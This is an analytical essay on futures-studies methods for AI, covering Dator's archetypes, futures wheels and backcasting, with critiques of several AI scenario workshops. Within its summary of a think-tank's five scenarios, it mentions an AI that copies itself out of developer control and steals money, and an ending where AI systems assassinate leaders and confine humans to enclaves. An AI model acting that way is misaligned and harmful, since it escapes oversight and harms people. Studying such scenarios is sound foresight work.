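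### Pairing AI scenarios with scenarios of society

In *Scenarios of AI and Scenarios of the Society*, Virmajoki and Laakkonen (2024) defend separating technology from society with an example from atomic history. In 1934 the physicist Leo Szilard filed a patent on the nuclear chain reaction and offered it to the British War Office, which turned it down. Chemists in Germany discovered nuclear fission in December 1938. The United States tested the first bomb in July 1945, when the Second World War was ending and the Cold War was about to begin.

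Virmajoki and Laakkonen ask what would have happened if these breakthroughs had come in the early 1930s. The Depression had driven many people towards extremist movements, Germany was beginning to rearm, Japan had ambitions in China, and the League of Nations was unable to prevent aggression. Governments might have used the bomb in regional wars, or fear of it might have prevented the Second World War. The same physics would have led to a very different history. They conclude that nobody can understand a technology's effects without understanding the world around it, and that much depends on when it arrives.

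Their method therefore has a group write several scenarios of how AI might develop and, separately, several scenarios of the society or organisation that will receive it. The group then "injects" each AI scenario into each social one and works out the result. In their example, the AI is software that groups research papers by similarity and suggests collaborations between distant fields. Hardly anyone uses it in a university that keeps its departments apart. In one that encourages researchers to work across departments, the software speeds up the creation of new fields, though researchers may rely on its suggestions too much. Two further cases, in which the software does not exist, complete a two-by-two matrix with technology on one axis and society on the other.

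Virmajoki and Laakkonen's argument from the atomic example requires only that the outcome would have been different, which few historians would deny. The example can't show which way history would have gone, and they acknowledge that direct evidence about events that never happened is impossible. The comparison with AI is weaker because AI systems, unlike a bomb, may run a ministry or carry out research, and so may change the society that a group has just described. Virmajoki and Laakkonen recognise that technology and society develop together, yet their procedure starts with two separate sets. A group could correct for this by adding a second round, in which it rewrites each society after the injection and then asks what kind of AI that society would build.

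The pairing also helps only if it describes society as boldly as it describes the technology. Virmajoki and Laakkonen's sketch of the world more than 15 years ahead includes artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what human minds can do), which they place in personalised education, medical diagnosis and the management of smart cities. They don't explain why schools, clinics and city administrations still exist, so the sketch is present-anchored. Examining AI under each of Dator's classes, as they suggest, could supply the missing variety. The four versions of the baseline scenario do this for a single AI scenario.

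### Sorting five AI scenarios

*The future of AI*, by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, is a good test of how widely a careful study covers the four classes. It contains five scenarios with two endings each, and most of the stories run from 2025 to some point between 2028 and 2032. Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) present them in the paper version, *Advanced AI*, as plausible futures for people who must make decisions under deep uncertainty. The study does not use Dator's classes, so the placements below are judgements.

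- Plateau: continued growth. Technical progress stalls, investors leave and then return, and in one ending AI becomes just another tool. In the other, hackers use freely available models to disrupt companies and local governments, but states respond by expanding their cyber agencies and business goes on.
- Big AI: continued growth. Five American companies dominate the market for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. Growth rises in both endings, and the conflict is about who profits and whether Europe can do without American services.
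- Diplomacy: discipline, but only just. Governments restrict AI after a system copies itself out of its developer's control and steals about 140,000 dollars. However, they restrain AI so that growth can continue safely. In the happier ending, licensed companies help raise world growth to 7 per cent a year, which Dator's disciplined society would not be aiming for.
- Arms race: continued growth, with today's rivalry between the United States and China extended and amplified. Dator's space futures provide a precedent, since one of his two variations on continued growth has the United States dominating the world by military force. One ending of the Centre's scenario breaks off during a war, at the edge of collapse.
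- Take-off: transformation. AI systems improve themselves, and by 2030 they run entire organisations while people approve their recommendations.

Three of the five scenarios fit continued growth, one fits transformation, one fits discipline on a generous reading, and none fits collapse. Counting the ten endings separately changes little. The war ending stops before showing how anyone lives afterwards. A movement in the Diplomacy scenario comes closest to Dator's discipline. Millions of people in it choose to live with as little AI as possible, but they remain a minority in a growing economy.

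The Centre for Future Generations states that "there is no business-as-usual scenario" among its five. This is true of office work, which AI changes in all of them, but firms, great powers and the pursuit of growth survive in most. They survive partly because the scenarios cover a short period, over which institutions usually last, and partly because of how the team selected the scenarios. The Centre's methodology page describes nine yes-or-no parameters, such as whether AI agents can make AI research at least three times as fast, which allow 2⁹ = 512 combinations. The team discarded those it considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy, and grouped the rest by similarity. For example, it left out powerful open models without large-scale misuse, although it said this combination was not unlikely, because it thought policymakers had more to learn from cases of misuse.

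All nine parameters concern AI itself or the way companies and governments compete and cooperate over it. The team treated job losses as a consequence of these parameters, and a public backlash or a global economic crisis as a background cause. This is a sensible way to keep the study manageable, but it means that society differs between scenarios mainly because AI does. The procedure is very unlikely to produce a scenario in which a society has already collapsed or given up growth for other reasons and then receives advanced AI. Virmajoki and Laakkonen's second set of scenarios would include this case.

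### Whether four classes cover the field

The claim that every image of the future fits one of four classes rests on Dator's own reading of the images. In a 1998 passage quoted in a post by the Institute for the Future (IFTF), he admitted that any such scheme "does violence to the richness" of people's images and that other futurists use different schemes. He still maintained that all the images he had met, in all cultures, fit his four classes. In his account of the sorting, he does not say how many images there were or mention a second person who sorted them independently.

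Two people classifying the same scenario might well disagree. By Dator's definition, the Diplomacy scenario arguably belongs under continued growth, while Virmajoki and Laakkonen count strict regulation of AI as discipline. Writers also define the classes differently. *The Workflow as Medium* (Ackerman, 2025) describes discipline as control in response to scarcity and transformation as a fundamental change in values, whereas Dator defines discipline by fundamental values and attributes transformation to technology. If users can stretch the classes this far, every image of the future will fit somewhere, and the claim that the four classes cover them all can never be proven wrong.

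Dator also sorted only images that people already held, so his collection could not include a future that nobody had thought of. He could reply that futures studies examines images of the future and does not claim to know the future itself. That reply is consistent, but it does not support his claim that the four classes are equally likely to occur.

Dator set aside "flat" images of the future, which he associated with societies that changed slowly or not at all. These images may matter more for AI than they did for his collection, because AI might make such a society possible again. Suppose a government uses AI systems to keep its laws, incomes and population exactly as they are for two hundred years. Nothing grows, collapses or becomes posthuman, so the only category left is discipline, and the case fits there only if keeping things as they are is a fundamental value.

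### Whether filling every class removes bias

Each class sets a scenario's direction but leaves the details to the writer, who can fill them with the concerns of the day. Dator did this himself in his collapse scenario for the space students, where terrorism and the "war on terrorism" help cause a worldwide depression, and "fanatic terrorists" roam outside the walled cities of the rich. The scenario departs from continued growth but is still full of the fears of the 2000s. A group could likewise write four AI futures, one in each class, and assume in all of them that people still earn wages.

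In *Manoa's four generic images of the futures*, Dator (2017) attributes the expectation of continuity to biology. If he is right, a single workshop is unlikely to remove familiarity bias. It can still achieve his more modest stated goal, which is for people to experience at least one future that differs substantially from the present so that they can question the assumption that the present will continue.

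Superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in almost every field, creates a different difficulty by making the transformation class very broad. The two endings of Take-off illustrate this. In one, AI systems consult people regularly, most countries pay everyone a basic income, and humanity pauses to decide what kind of future it wants. In the other, AI systems assassinate dozens of leaders within a day and build a common successor. By 2196, the remaining 220 million people live in comfortable enclaves that they are not allowed to leave. Both endings count as transformation, so a planner can't tell from that label alone whether to hope for a future or prevent it.

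Virmajoki and Laakkonen suggest part of a solution when they write that nothing is a collapse in itself, only from the point of view of someone affected. The second ending is a collapse for the people in the enclaves, even though the successor system achieves the goal it was built to pursue. A group should therefore say for whom a future counts as transformation.

Another solution is to write more than four scenarios, which Dator allows as long as each class appears at least once. A group that expects superintelligence could write three transformation scenarios, one in which people direct the AI systems, one in which the AI systems look after people, and one in which the AI systems ignore people. This makes the transformation class usable again, although the useful distinctions now come from the group's own question about control, much as they would in a matrix.

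The archetypes can also turn into "unimaginative cliches", so FoAM's *Four Generic Futures*, a guide to the technique, recommends careful guidance by a facilitator. For AI, the likely clichés are a booming tech economy, ruins, a surveillance state and a merger of minds with machines. FoAM's advice is in tension with Dator's preference for letting groups manage themselves. A group without guidance may fall back on films it has seen, but a facilitator may impose her own clichés.

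To prevent this, the Manoa school has participants discuss the history of their community and the new issues it faces before they enter any room, which gives them local details to work with. Dator's *Four images of the future* also lists energy, the economy, the environment and government as matters that all thinking about the future must now include. A group that has to explain how its surveillance state gets its electricity, and who pays for it, will soon have to go beyond the film.

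Dator would expect some of the results to look ridiculous at first. He wants the four futures to represent views that some people sincerely hold, even if others find them stale. A group that presents the four archetypes as its conclusions has stopped at the fourth of seven steps, before participants develop a preferred future of their own.

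## Futures wheels and higher-order consequences

Dator's classes leave a scenario's details to the writer. A group can work them out with a futures wheel. The group writes a change in the centre of a sheet of paper, its direct consequences in a ring around it, and the consequences of those in a second ring. A third ring usually completes the wheel.

Jerome Glenn invented the futures wheel in 1971, when he was a graduate student in education. He recalls in *The Futures Wheel* (2021) that it spread through workshops on school curricula at the University of Massachusetts. Consultants, companies and policy advisers later adopted it, sometimes under other names such as "impact wheel".

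### Adding, linking and reviewing consequences

Bengston's *The Futures Wheel*, a US Forest Service research note with the same title as Glenn's chapter, breaks the exercise into steps.

1. The organisers describe the central change in a page or less, so that non-experts can grasp it.
2. They form groups of four to six people with different backgrounds.
3. A facilitator asks, "If this occurs, then what might happen next?" Participants answer in turn, and the facilitator writes down consequences that follow directly, with no other event in between. Good, bad and improbable consequences are all welcome.
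4. The group finishes each ring before it starts the next. Bengston warns that people who race from a first-order consequence to a third-order one think in a straight line and have poorer ideas.
5. The group stops at the third ring, because anything further out is too tenuous.
6. In some versions, the group then scores every entry, for example for desirability and likelihood.

In Glenn's version, before the second ring, the leader asks the group to forget the change in the centre and think only about the entry in front of them. This addresses present-anchoring because participants have to respond to a new situation, whereas most of them already have an opinion about the original change.

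A futures wheel can also link entries across branches. In a wheel for the US National Security Agency, the futurist David Snyder drew single, double and triple lines for first-, second- and third-order links. The need for more software funding followed directly from rising software costs, but also indirectly, through dependence on contractors and higher costs in general. Some links form loops, as when new highways attract drivers, who cause congestion, which leads to more highways.

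Snyder's wheel contained both "more control" and "less control". Glenn sees such contradictions as useful, since they show that managers might react to the same event in opposite ways. *Introduction to the Futures Wheel*, a workshop guide from the United Nations Development Programme, also tells teams to keep contradictions and repetitions. It asks for at least one positive and one negative consequence in every ring and warns against vague verbs. "Overcrowding affects education", for instance, does not specify whose education changes or how, and vague entries lead to even vaguer ones in the next ring.

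Groups can fill the rings quickly and then edit the entries to make them more realistic, or they can debate each entry before writing it down. Glenn noticed that neither procedure guarantees a broad range of consequences, because economists, for example, mostly think of economic ones. His second version therefore requires consequences in domains that the group chooses beforehand, such as politics, culture, technology and the environment. *Speculating the Impacts of Mediated Social Touch Technology* (2026) applies a related method, called Future Ripples, to devices that transmit touch over a distance. In this method, participants first scan the present for trends and early signs of change.

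A futures wheel looks like an event tree, which engineers use to analyse accidents, but the branches mean different things. In an event tree, exactly one branch happens at each fork. If a government has a 60 per cent chance of replacing lost income tax in time, it has a 40 per cent chance of failing to. An analyst can multiply the probabilities along each path, and the probabilities of all the end points add up to 1. In a futures wheel, the consequences of a change can all happen, or none of them, and the lines carry no probabilities. The number of entries in the outer ring therefore doesn't indicate how likely any of them is.

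### A wheel for office work

Suppose a group puts "AI systems do most office work" in the centre. The first ring might contain five entries:

- Employers pay far fewer people to do office work.
- A single person can buy bookkeeping, contracts and marketing for very little.
- One manager can direct thousands of AI systems.
- Writing an application, a complaint or a lawsuit costs almost nothing.
- Office districts lose most of their daytime visitors.

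None of these first-order consequences contradicts the baseline scenario, in which people still work for firms and earn wages. The group now takes the entry about cheap bookkeeping, ignores the centre of the wheel, and finds three second-order consequences. Skilled workers leave their employers and sell directly to customers. Large firms lose the advantage of having their own legal and accounting departments. Banks receive millions of loan applications from one-person businesses.

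The group derives three third-order consequences from the departure of skilled workers. Most people earn money from customers instead of wages from an employer. They lose sick pay and other protections that come with a job. Governments lose the income tax that employers used to deduct from pay.

The first of these contradicts the baseline scenario, so the group needs to explain why firms and wages still exist in it. Perhaps firms survive because they own expensive machines or trusted brands, or because customers want a company they can sue if something goes wrong. If the group can't find a reason, it should change the scenario.

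Other branches may lead to the opposite outcome. A manager who can direct thousands of AI systems might buy up competitors, until a few enormous firms employ nearly everyone who still has a job. Both chains start from the same change, so the wheel raises the question of whether cheap administration helps small firms more than large ones, which the group would have to investigate by other means.

A real wheel on this subject could become very large. Bengston recommends the method for narrow, well-defined changes and notes that a broad change can produce 15 to 20 first-order consequences or more. If each consequence had five branches, 20 first-order consequences would lead to 100 second-order and 500 third-order ones. A group with one afternoon would do better to put a narrow change in the centre, such as "AI systems do the bookkeeping for most small firms in Germany".

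### Reading the outer ring

Even a modest futures wheel has most of its entries in the outer ring. If five first-order consequences each lead to three second-order ones, and each of those leads to three more, the wheel has 5 + 15 + 45 = 65 entries, 45 of them in the third ring. If the central change happens and each step has a 70 per cent chance of occurring once the previous one has, a chain of three steps has a probability of 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 0.34.

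| Ring | Entries | Chance that the chain holds | Entries expected to come about this way |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5 | 0.70 | 3.5 |
| Second | 15 | 0.49 | 7.4 |
| Third | 45 | 0.34 | 15.4 |

About 30 of the 45 outer entries would therefore not happen by the route the group drew, even though each step was more likely than not. If the central change has only a 50 per cent chance, the probability for an outer entry falls to about 0.17. Participants may not notice this, partly because a detailed story can feel more probable than its parts allow.

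Later entries also depend on earlier ones. Each first-order consequence leads to three second-order and nine third-order ones, so if office districts stay busy after all, the wheel no longer shows how the 12 later entries on that branch would come about. A planner should not count nine worrying entries on one branch as nine separate warnings.

However, the figure of 0.34 applies only to this chain, and the final entry could also come about in another way. A change in tax law could leave most people without an employer, even if cheap bookkeeping does not. An entry becomes more likely when it appears on several branches. If two independent routes each have a probability of 0.34, the probability that at least one holds is about 0.57. The increase is smaller if the routes share an early step.

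Outer entries are therefore poor forecasts, but they can still be useful as questions and as things to watch for. A ministry worried about losing the tax that employers deduct from pay can check every year whether skilled workers are leaving their employers, and stop worrying about this branch if they are not.

### How familiarity comes back

Some groups add a consequence only if every member finds it plausible. Glenn attributes this "rule of unanimity" to Peter Wagschal, who wanted to keep groups from conclusions "so speculative as to be of little worth in assessing alternative futures". Stricter screening could partly achieve this. If it raised the chance of each step from 70 to 90 per cent, the probability that a chain of three would hold would rise from 0.34 to 0.73.

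But Derbyshire and colleagues report that people tend to judge plausibility by past experience. A unanimity rule therefore lets the member with the narrowest expectations veto entries that everyone else accepts. Suppose each of five members has a 95 per cent chance of accepting a familiar consequence and a 60 per cent chance of accepting an equally sound but unfamiliar one. If they judge independently, all five will accept the familiar consequence 77 per cent of the time (0.95⁵) and the unfamiliar one only 8 per cent of the time (0.6⁵). Rejecting an entry also removes every consequence that would have branched from it. In the wheel above, one member who could not imagine skilled workers leaving their employers would have prevented the group from reaching the contradiction with the baseline scenario.

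Real group members do not judge independently. A good argument may win over a sceptic, but the person with the unusual idea may equally give in or never mention it. A group could reduce this problem by accepting any consequence that one member can explain step by step and writing objections next to it. The group could then see which entries are weak and remove them once the wheel is complete.

The statement at the centre of the wheel can also carry over assumptions from the present, and nobody questions it during the exercise. A wheel from Glenn's 1989 book *Future Mind*, about the future of the videocassette recorder, is an unintentional example. He imagined a recorder that would obey spoken commands, search remote video collections, take electronic payments and recommend programmes based on what its owner had watched. All of these features became ordinary, but streaming services provided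 them and the recorder disappeared. A wheel centred on "AI systems do most office work" may make the same mistake, because it assumes that the work will still exist. Much of that work consists of reports and forms that one office sends to another, and two AI systems might settle the same matters without exchanging any documents.

### Applications in the US Forest Service

Bengston and his colleagues at the US Forest Service have used a structured version of the futures wheel called the Implications Wheel, developed by the futurist Joel Barker. In *Anticipating cascading change in land use*, Bengston, Dockry and Shifley examined a slow change in the northern United States, where most forests are of similar age and are growing old together. The 70 participants, mainly scientists and other forestry professionals, met in three workshops and worked in groups of five or six. The researchers supplied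 five first-order consequences in advance, and the groups added 65 second-order and 319 third-order ones. Groups accepted any suggestion they agreed was direct and possible, which is a much weaker test than requiring everyone to find it plausible.

Some of the results extend beyond forestry. In one chain, forests become less resilient, so sawmills can no longer count on their timber supply, and schools in the mill towns decline. In another, the loss of resilience increases erosion and run-off, and cities flood more often. The most frequent themes, however, were conflict, loss of biodiversity, lower resilience and fewer options for managers, and Bengston and colleagues admit that this list contains few surprises. The less familiar consequences were among the entries that appeared only once, which made up 31 per cent of the second ring and 42 per cent of the third.

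Bengston and colleagues suggest that a consequence may be more likely if several groups reach it by different paths. This holds if the paths are real and separate. But people from one profession share assumptions, so they may reach the same consequence because they were all already worried about it.

The groups scored each consequence from −5 to +5 for desirability and from 1 to 9 for likelihood, and members who disagreed could submit a "minority report". Minority reports are a good way to preserve disagreement, but the likelihood scores are easy to misread. One group gave falling land values a 5 and the resulting sale of forest for building a 7. These scores are consistent if the 7 means "likely, once land values have fallen". If it means "likely overall", the sales would also need other causes, because they are rated more likely than the fall in land values.

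The difference is much larger in *Abrupt climate change* (Bengston, Crabtree and Hujala, 2020). At a forestry conference in 2019, 32 participants explored a sudden shift in the climate and rated many harmful consequences as highly likely. The paper also cites a 2007 estimate by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change that put the chance of such a shift within decades to a century at less than 10 per cent. A consequence that is almost certain after the shift therefore has less than a 10 per cent chance of coming about because of it. The same reasoning applies to a wheel with superintelligence in the centre.

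Preparing that wheel also showed that people find it hard to name direct consequences. Six people from different disciplines wrote down 36 candidates for the first ring, but many were indirect, ambiguous or duplicates, and the researchers kept five. They chose the first ring themselves partly to make it broad, since a narrow one limits every ring outside it. But this also lets the organisers' own image of the future shape the wheel before participants contribute.

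Neither exercise had a comparison group, so they cannot show that a wheel reveals more than a discussion would. Bengston and colleagues cite an experiment by James Schreier in which unstructured brainstorming produced mostly first-order consequences, a few second-order ones and almost no third-order ones. Schreier published it as a research note for Barker's Implications Wheel, so independent replication would be valuable. The result is believable but partly built into the method, because a facilitator who demands a third ring will get one. It shows that the wheel changes what participants list, but not whether their answers are accurate. In the forest study, Bengston and colleagues consider it difficult or even impossible to assess whether the consequences are valid. They could have made some of them testable by adding a date and a measurable outcome, such as school budgets in mill towns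 in 2030.

### Wheels compared with free-form brainstorming

Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026), in *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*, compared the futures wheel with free-form brainstorming. They ran ten workshops with 54 people. In six, teams listed the benefits and risks of an imagined chatbot companion, along with measures against the risks. Two teams used a futures wheel, two brainstormed on a blank canvas, and two used empathy mapping, in which people describe what a particular user sees, says, does, hears, thinks and feels. One team in each pair had help from an AI tool. The other four workshops dealt with a system for monitoring patients and allocating donor kidneys, and used only the wheel and empathy mapping.

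Five raters scored each entry. They came from a pool of 90 people recruited online, whom the researchers call experts because they worked in law or AI engineering and used AI at least three times a week.

For the chatbot, teams with AI help produced 48 per cent more entries. Raters found their risks more plausible (3.86 against 3.56 out of 5) and more probable (4.83 against 4.40 out of 7), but hardly more unique, meaning specific to this use of AI (1.89 against 1.87 out of 3), or more novel (1.83 against 1.80 out of 3). Govers and colleagues conclude that AI help did not make the ideas more creative, although their results table marks a small gain in the novelty of benefits (2.02 against 1.90) as statistically significant. For the kidney system, the risks identified with AI help were more unique and the mitigations more effective, but the benefits were less unique. The tool ran on GPT-4.1,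 a model from April 2025, and newer models might do better.

Whether the wheel itself did better than free-form work is harder to find out. The main text reports "a clear advantage for structured methods over the baseline", and Govers and colleagues dropped free-form brainstorming from the kidney workshops for this reason. The figures are in an appendix, which lists each ring separately and does not test the wheel as a whole. For the chatbot's risks, it gives these averages:

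| Method | Plausibility (1–5) | Probability (1–7) | Uniqueness (1–3) | Novelty (1–3) | Severity (1–5) | Risks per workshop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free-form | 3.72 | 4.63 | 1.84 | 1.79 | 3.34 | 67 |
| Wheel, first ring | 3.69 | 4.51 | 1.91 | 1.83 | 3.40 | 33 |
| Wheel, second ring | 3.55 | 4.48 | 1.81 | 1.71 | 3.44 | 50 |
| Wheel, third ring | 3.32 | 4.34 | 1.69 | 1.80 | 3.46 | 28 |
| Empathy mapping | 4.03 | 4.98 | 2.01 | 1.90 | 3.61 | 78 |

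The wheel produced more risks than free-form work (111 across all rings, against 67), and raters considered them slightly more severe. They were not clearly more unique or novel, and they were less plausible. The same is true of the chatbot's benefits, where free-form entries scored 2.12 for novelty and the three rings scored 2.03, 2.13 and 1.90. The quality advantage that the main text reports for structured methods comes mainly from empathy mapping.

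Even these differences are uncertain, because only one workshop used each combination of method and AI help. A single imaginative participant could account for the gap between two methods, and more raters would not solve this problem.

The ratings for the outer ring broadly fit the expectation that a consequence becomes less likely with each uncertain step leading to it. From the first ring to the third, the plausibility ratings for risks fell from 3.69 to 3.32 for the chatbot and from 3.79 to 2.72 for the kidney system. The chatbot's probability ratings fell only from 4.51 to 4.34, much less than three uncertain steps would suggest. Raters may have judged each risk by itself, without considering how likely the earlier steps were.

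The wheel teams also followed the rule of unanimity, so they may have discarded their strangest ideas before any rater saw them. Govers and colleagues did not test a wheel without the rule, so they cannot tell how much it mattered. Their instructions also kept the teams close to the present. Participants played developers at the company that makes the system, looked for risks that such developers could realistically address, and knew that plausibility would count in the scoring. These instructions are sensible for assessing a product, but they put a prediction such as the end of companies outside the task. The experiment therefore can't establish whether a wheel makes scenarios of a society with advanced AI less anchored to the present.

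The material participants read before drawing a futures wheel may affect the results more than the wheel itself. In *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks* (Zhou, Bogucka and Quercia, 2026), 40 young chatbot users from non-Western countries drew futures wheels in 11 teams. Some teams started from a list of risks written by AI practitioners, and others from a list generated by language models that played the chatbot's stakeholders and shared ideas with one another. Teams with the second list found more risks, especially risks to society as a whole. Every team used a wheel, so the difference must come from the lists or the teams themselves. To counter familiarity bias, a facilitator could hand out unfamiliar material before anyone draws the first ring.

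## Backcasting from a chosen future

A futures wheel works outwards from one change. In backcasting, a group instead describes a future, usually one it wants, and works back to the present, asking at each stage what must already have happened. The group has to find out whether any path leads to that future, but it doesn't have to show that current trends do.

### Energy goals and unwelcome trends

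Backcasting comes from energy policy. After the oil shocks of the 1970s, Amory Lovins and other analysts studied "soft energy paths", which relied on efficiency and renewable sources. *Integrated Backcasting*, by Wilson, Tansey and Leroy, reports that these studies took experts' descriptions of a desirable future and analysed how feasible it was. John Robinson gave the method its name in *Energy backcasting* (1982). Analysts first set policy goals and then work out how a country could meet them. Robinson's *Futures under glass* (1990) proposed the method for changes over 20 to 100 years, including national environment and development problems. According to a definition quoted on the website Process Arts, backcasting shows whether the chosen future is physically feasible and which policies it would require.

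Forecasts can work badly for such problems because people act on them. WikiEducator's *Backcasting explained* gives the example of a government agency that predicts road traffic will grow by 50 per cent in ten years and builds roads for the extra cars. The new roads then help make the prediction come true. If the agency instead aimed to cut traffic by 20 per cent, it would look for different policies.

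Karl Dreborg's 1996 article focuses on the contrast between backcasting and forecasting, and includes a table that Cognitive Edge (2012) later adapted. In a review of British energy scenarios that cites Dreborg and Robinson, Mander and colleagues (2008) argue that problems such as climate change require society to move away from long-term trends. Sustainable Brands' *Backcasting a Roadmap to Transformational Change* recommends backcasting for complex problems when small improvements are not enough, markets ignore important side effects, and dominant trends are part of the problem.

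Whether AI fits this description depends on what people regard as the problem. Those content with the baseline scenario, in which people still live on wages in 2045, can extend current trends. But if someone thinks it dangerous to depend on wages while AI systems do most office work, they have a reason to work backward from a different 2045.

### From the end state back to the present

The procedure has four steps.

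1. The group describes the end state precisely enough to check, with a date and, where possible, quantities.
2. It asks what must be true shortly before that date, then what those conditions require in turn, until it reaches the present.
3. It tests each stage for money, materials, time, and people with the power and a reason to act.
4. If a stage fails, the group looks for another path, moves the date or changes the end state.

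The futurist Andy Hines and his colleagues added a forward check to backcasting. They worked back from scenarios for 2090 to 2060 and then to 2035, then forecast from 2035 to 2060 and compared the results for plausibility. The check is useful because working backwards mainly identifies the conditions for a future, and a society may meet every condition for 2035 and still develop in another direction. Hines took his end states from four archetypes close to Dator's generic futures. They include collapse, so a group can also backcast from a future it would rather avoid.

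Backcasting is easy to confuse with other methods that begin with an outcome or end with a date.

| Method | What people take as given | What they ask | What they produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | Present conditions and past trends | What will probably happen? | A claim that can later be scored |
| Backcasting | A future society | What would have to happen first, and could it? | A path, or a reason why there is none |
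| Backward planning | A goal and roughly known tasks | Which task comes last, and which comes before it? | An ordered list of tasks |
| Premortem | The failure of a plan | What caused it? | A list of possible causes |

A group that backcasts from a society without wages doesn't know whether such a society is possible, and other people would have to take most of the steps. Planning backwards from an exam is different because the student knows the exam exists and can do all the revision herself.

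Like a premortem, backcasting can use prospective hindsight, but it usually assumes that the desired future came about, which may hide obstacles. The Association for Psychological Science's *Trying to Get Ahead?* suggests that in personal planning, people who start from the goal take success for granted, while people who start from the present have to think about what might stop them. A group could therefore complete its path and then imagine that the plan failed halfway.

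### A 2045 in which people no longer depend on wages

Suppose a group chooses this end state for a rich European country:

> In 2045, every adult receives 20,000 euros a year in 2026 prices, with or without a job. Many people still work for pay, but nobody needs a wage to eat, rent a home or see a doctor.

The group's first idea is a public fund that owns shares in AI companies and pays out its returns. If the fund earns 4 per cent a year after inflation, it needs 500,000 euros per adult. Building it in 15 annual payments from 2030 to 2044 would take about 25,000 euros per adult each year, more than the 20,000 euros the fund would later pay out. If the country produces 60,000 euros per adult, that is over 40 per cent of its output. Even if the fund earned 10 per cent a year while it grew, the yearly payment would be about 15,700 euros, so the cost alone rules out this path, at least by 2045.

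The group then tries to fund the payment from each year's taxes. At today's output, 20,000 euros per adult would cost a third of national output, less any pensions and benefits that the payment replaces. If output per adult doubles by 2045, which requires growth of about 3.7 per cent a year, the cost falls to a sixth. That is still a large share but no longer impossible, so the group can work backwards.

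| Year | What must be true by then | Institution that changes |
|---|---|---|
| 2045 | Every adult receives 20,000 euros a year | Wages, which become optional |
| 2041 | People without jobs can get medical care, a pension and a lease as easily as employees | Social insurance, landlords and banks |
| 2037 | Taxes on AI companies, land and energy raise more than taxes on wages | The national budget |
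| 2033 | Every adult receives a first payment of 5,000 euros a year | The benefits system |
| 2029 | Large economies agree to tax AI companies where their customers live | International tax rules |
| 2026 | Most working-age adults depend on wages, and governments depend heavily on taxing them | None yet |

International tax rules have to change first, although they don't appear in the description of the end state. Jobs, the most visible institution in the baseline scenario, can stay much as they are until the late 2030s.

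The chain breaks most easily at the 2029 agreement. Most voters will still live on wages then and may see no need for a new tax. The countries where the AI companies are based would also lose revenue by signing. Voters might demand the tax by 2037, but by then revenue from taxes on wages could be falling and the companies could be much harder to confront. The group might repair the chain by having the European Union tax the companies' sales to its own residents without waiting for anyone else. The group would then need to find out whether the companies would pay or withdraw, a much narrower question than whether people can live without wages.

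### Two exercises on advanced AI

*Building a European AI Ecosystem of Excellence* (Aires Gomes, Crichton-Miller et al., 2025) describes a two-day workshop at CEPS, a Brussels think tank. Six of the 21 experts worked at CEPS, and the others came from organisations such as the OECD, LinkedIn and the Future of Life Institute. They worked back from two versions of 2045. In the first, companies lead AI research, capabilities grow exponentially, AI systems replace many workers, and countries coordinate their rules. In the second, governments lead research, progress is slow, AI systems mostly assist workers, and countries set their rules separately.

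CEPS staff assembled these futures from the first day's discussions. They deliberately mixed good and bad features instead of having the experts choose desirable futures. They then asked the experts which policies would make the most of each future. The experts found this difficult because they had to accept constraints they would have liked to remove.

For the first future, they sorted their steps by difficulty and did not date them:

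- Relatively easy and short-term: tax incentives for companies that retrain staff, and standards for data quality in each sector.
- Harder but still short-term: worker representation across professions, and performance measures that include well-being.
- Hard and long-term: sharing productivity gains, shorter working hours, and support for people who take part in civic life.

The path broke down at redistribution, as in the wage example. The experts could not agree on what to redistribute (money, computing power, personal AI agents or robots) or whether to do it nationally, across Europe or worldwide. They also doubted that people would accept the institutions in charge, and one said that "governments might be less trusted than companies". Some thought a government could act as quickly as the United States did in the New Deal, while others expected automation to outpace elections and legislation.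 The experts repeatedly discussed universal basic income but never settled who would pay it or how much would be enough. They also failed to explain why anyone would invest if AI pushed production costs, and perhaps profits, towards zero.

These results are useful because they show specific gaps in a future that many people describe without explaining how it would work. The second future produced more familiar steps, including public computing centres, government contracts for small AI companies, AI training and early retirement. The experts expected employment to remain normal, and slow progress is a reason it might. Slow progress is a weaker reason to expect, as they did, that the EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, would still be central to regulation.

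*Applying History to Inform Anticipatory AI Governance* (Lempert, Welburn and colleagues, 2025) presents a more radical pair of end states. In June 2024, RAND and the Long Run Institute held a one-day workshop in Washington for 12 people, including business leaders, technologists, officials and two former members of Congress. Most already had ties to one of the two organisers. One group received "Rising Choir", set in 2045, in which an AI tool lets billions of people vote directly on public decisions, there are two humanoid robots per person, and the world economy is 20 times as large. The other received "The Singularis", in which people enhanced with AI live peacefully alongside unenhanced people and everyone works ten hours a week. Both futures include a universal basic income.

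The organisers asked participants to imagine that they had written a bestseller in 2045 about how AI had unexpectedly enabled people to flourish. They had to explain which actions between 2025 and 2030 had mattered most and what surprises had followed. A journalist then interviewed one member of each group as if they were the author.

The Rising Choir group spent much of the morning disputing its scenario. It doubted the twentyfold growth, which would require about 16 per cent a year for two decades, and pointed out that new technologies have not always raised productivity. The other group found a concrete path to its scenario, in which patients with chronic illnesses or disabilities demand AI implants, regulators approve them as treatments, and the treatments gradually turn into enhancements. This raised the question of who would decide which enhancements to allow.

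Over lunch, historians presented cases on investment booms, monopolies and machines that displaced workers. Lempert and colleagues describe the morning's pathways as "relatively familiar" and think the discussion broadened afterwards. The Rising Choir group, for example, began to ask which 20th-century institutions would need rebuilding. But the groups had also had more time to think by then, and there was no comparison group without the history. Lempert and colleagues acknowledge they did not formally evaluate the history's effect, and suggest surveys before and after future workshops.

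The workshop's final discussion centred on monopolies, technical expertise in government and international cooperation. These are reasonable first steps, since existing institutions have to take them, but they would also suit the baseline scenario. Participants were given a very different 2045 to work from, but the policies they listed for the 2020s did not differ to the same degree.

### Experiments on planning backwards

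No comparable controlled experiment tests backcasting on whole societies. The closest research concerns personal goals. *Relative Effects of Forward and Backward Planning on Goal Pursuit* (Park, Lu and Hedgcock, 2017) compared people who planned steps in chronological order with people who worked backward from the goal. Its five studies involved about 300 university students, according to KQED's *How Reverse Planning for Goals Can Help Students Succeed in School*.

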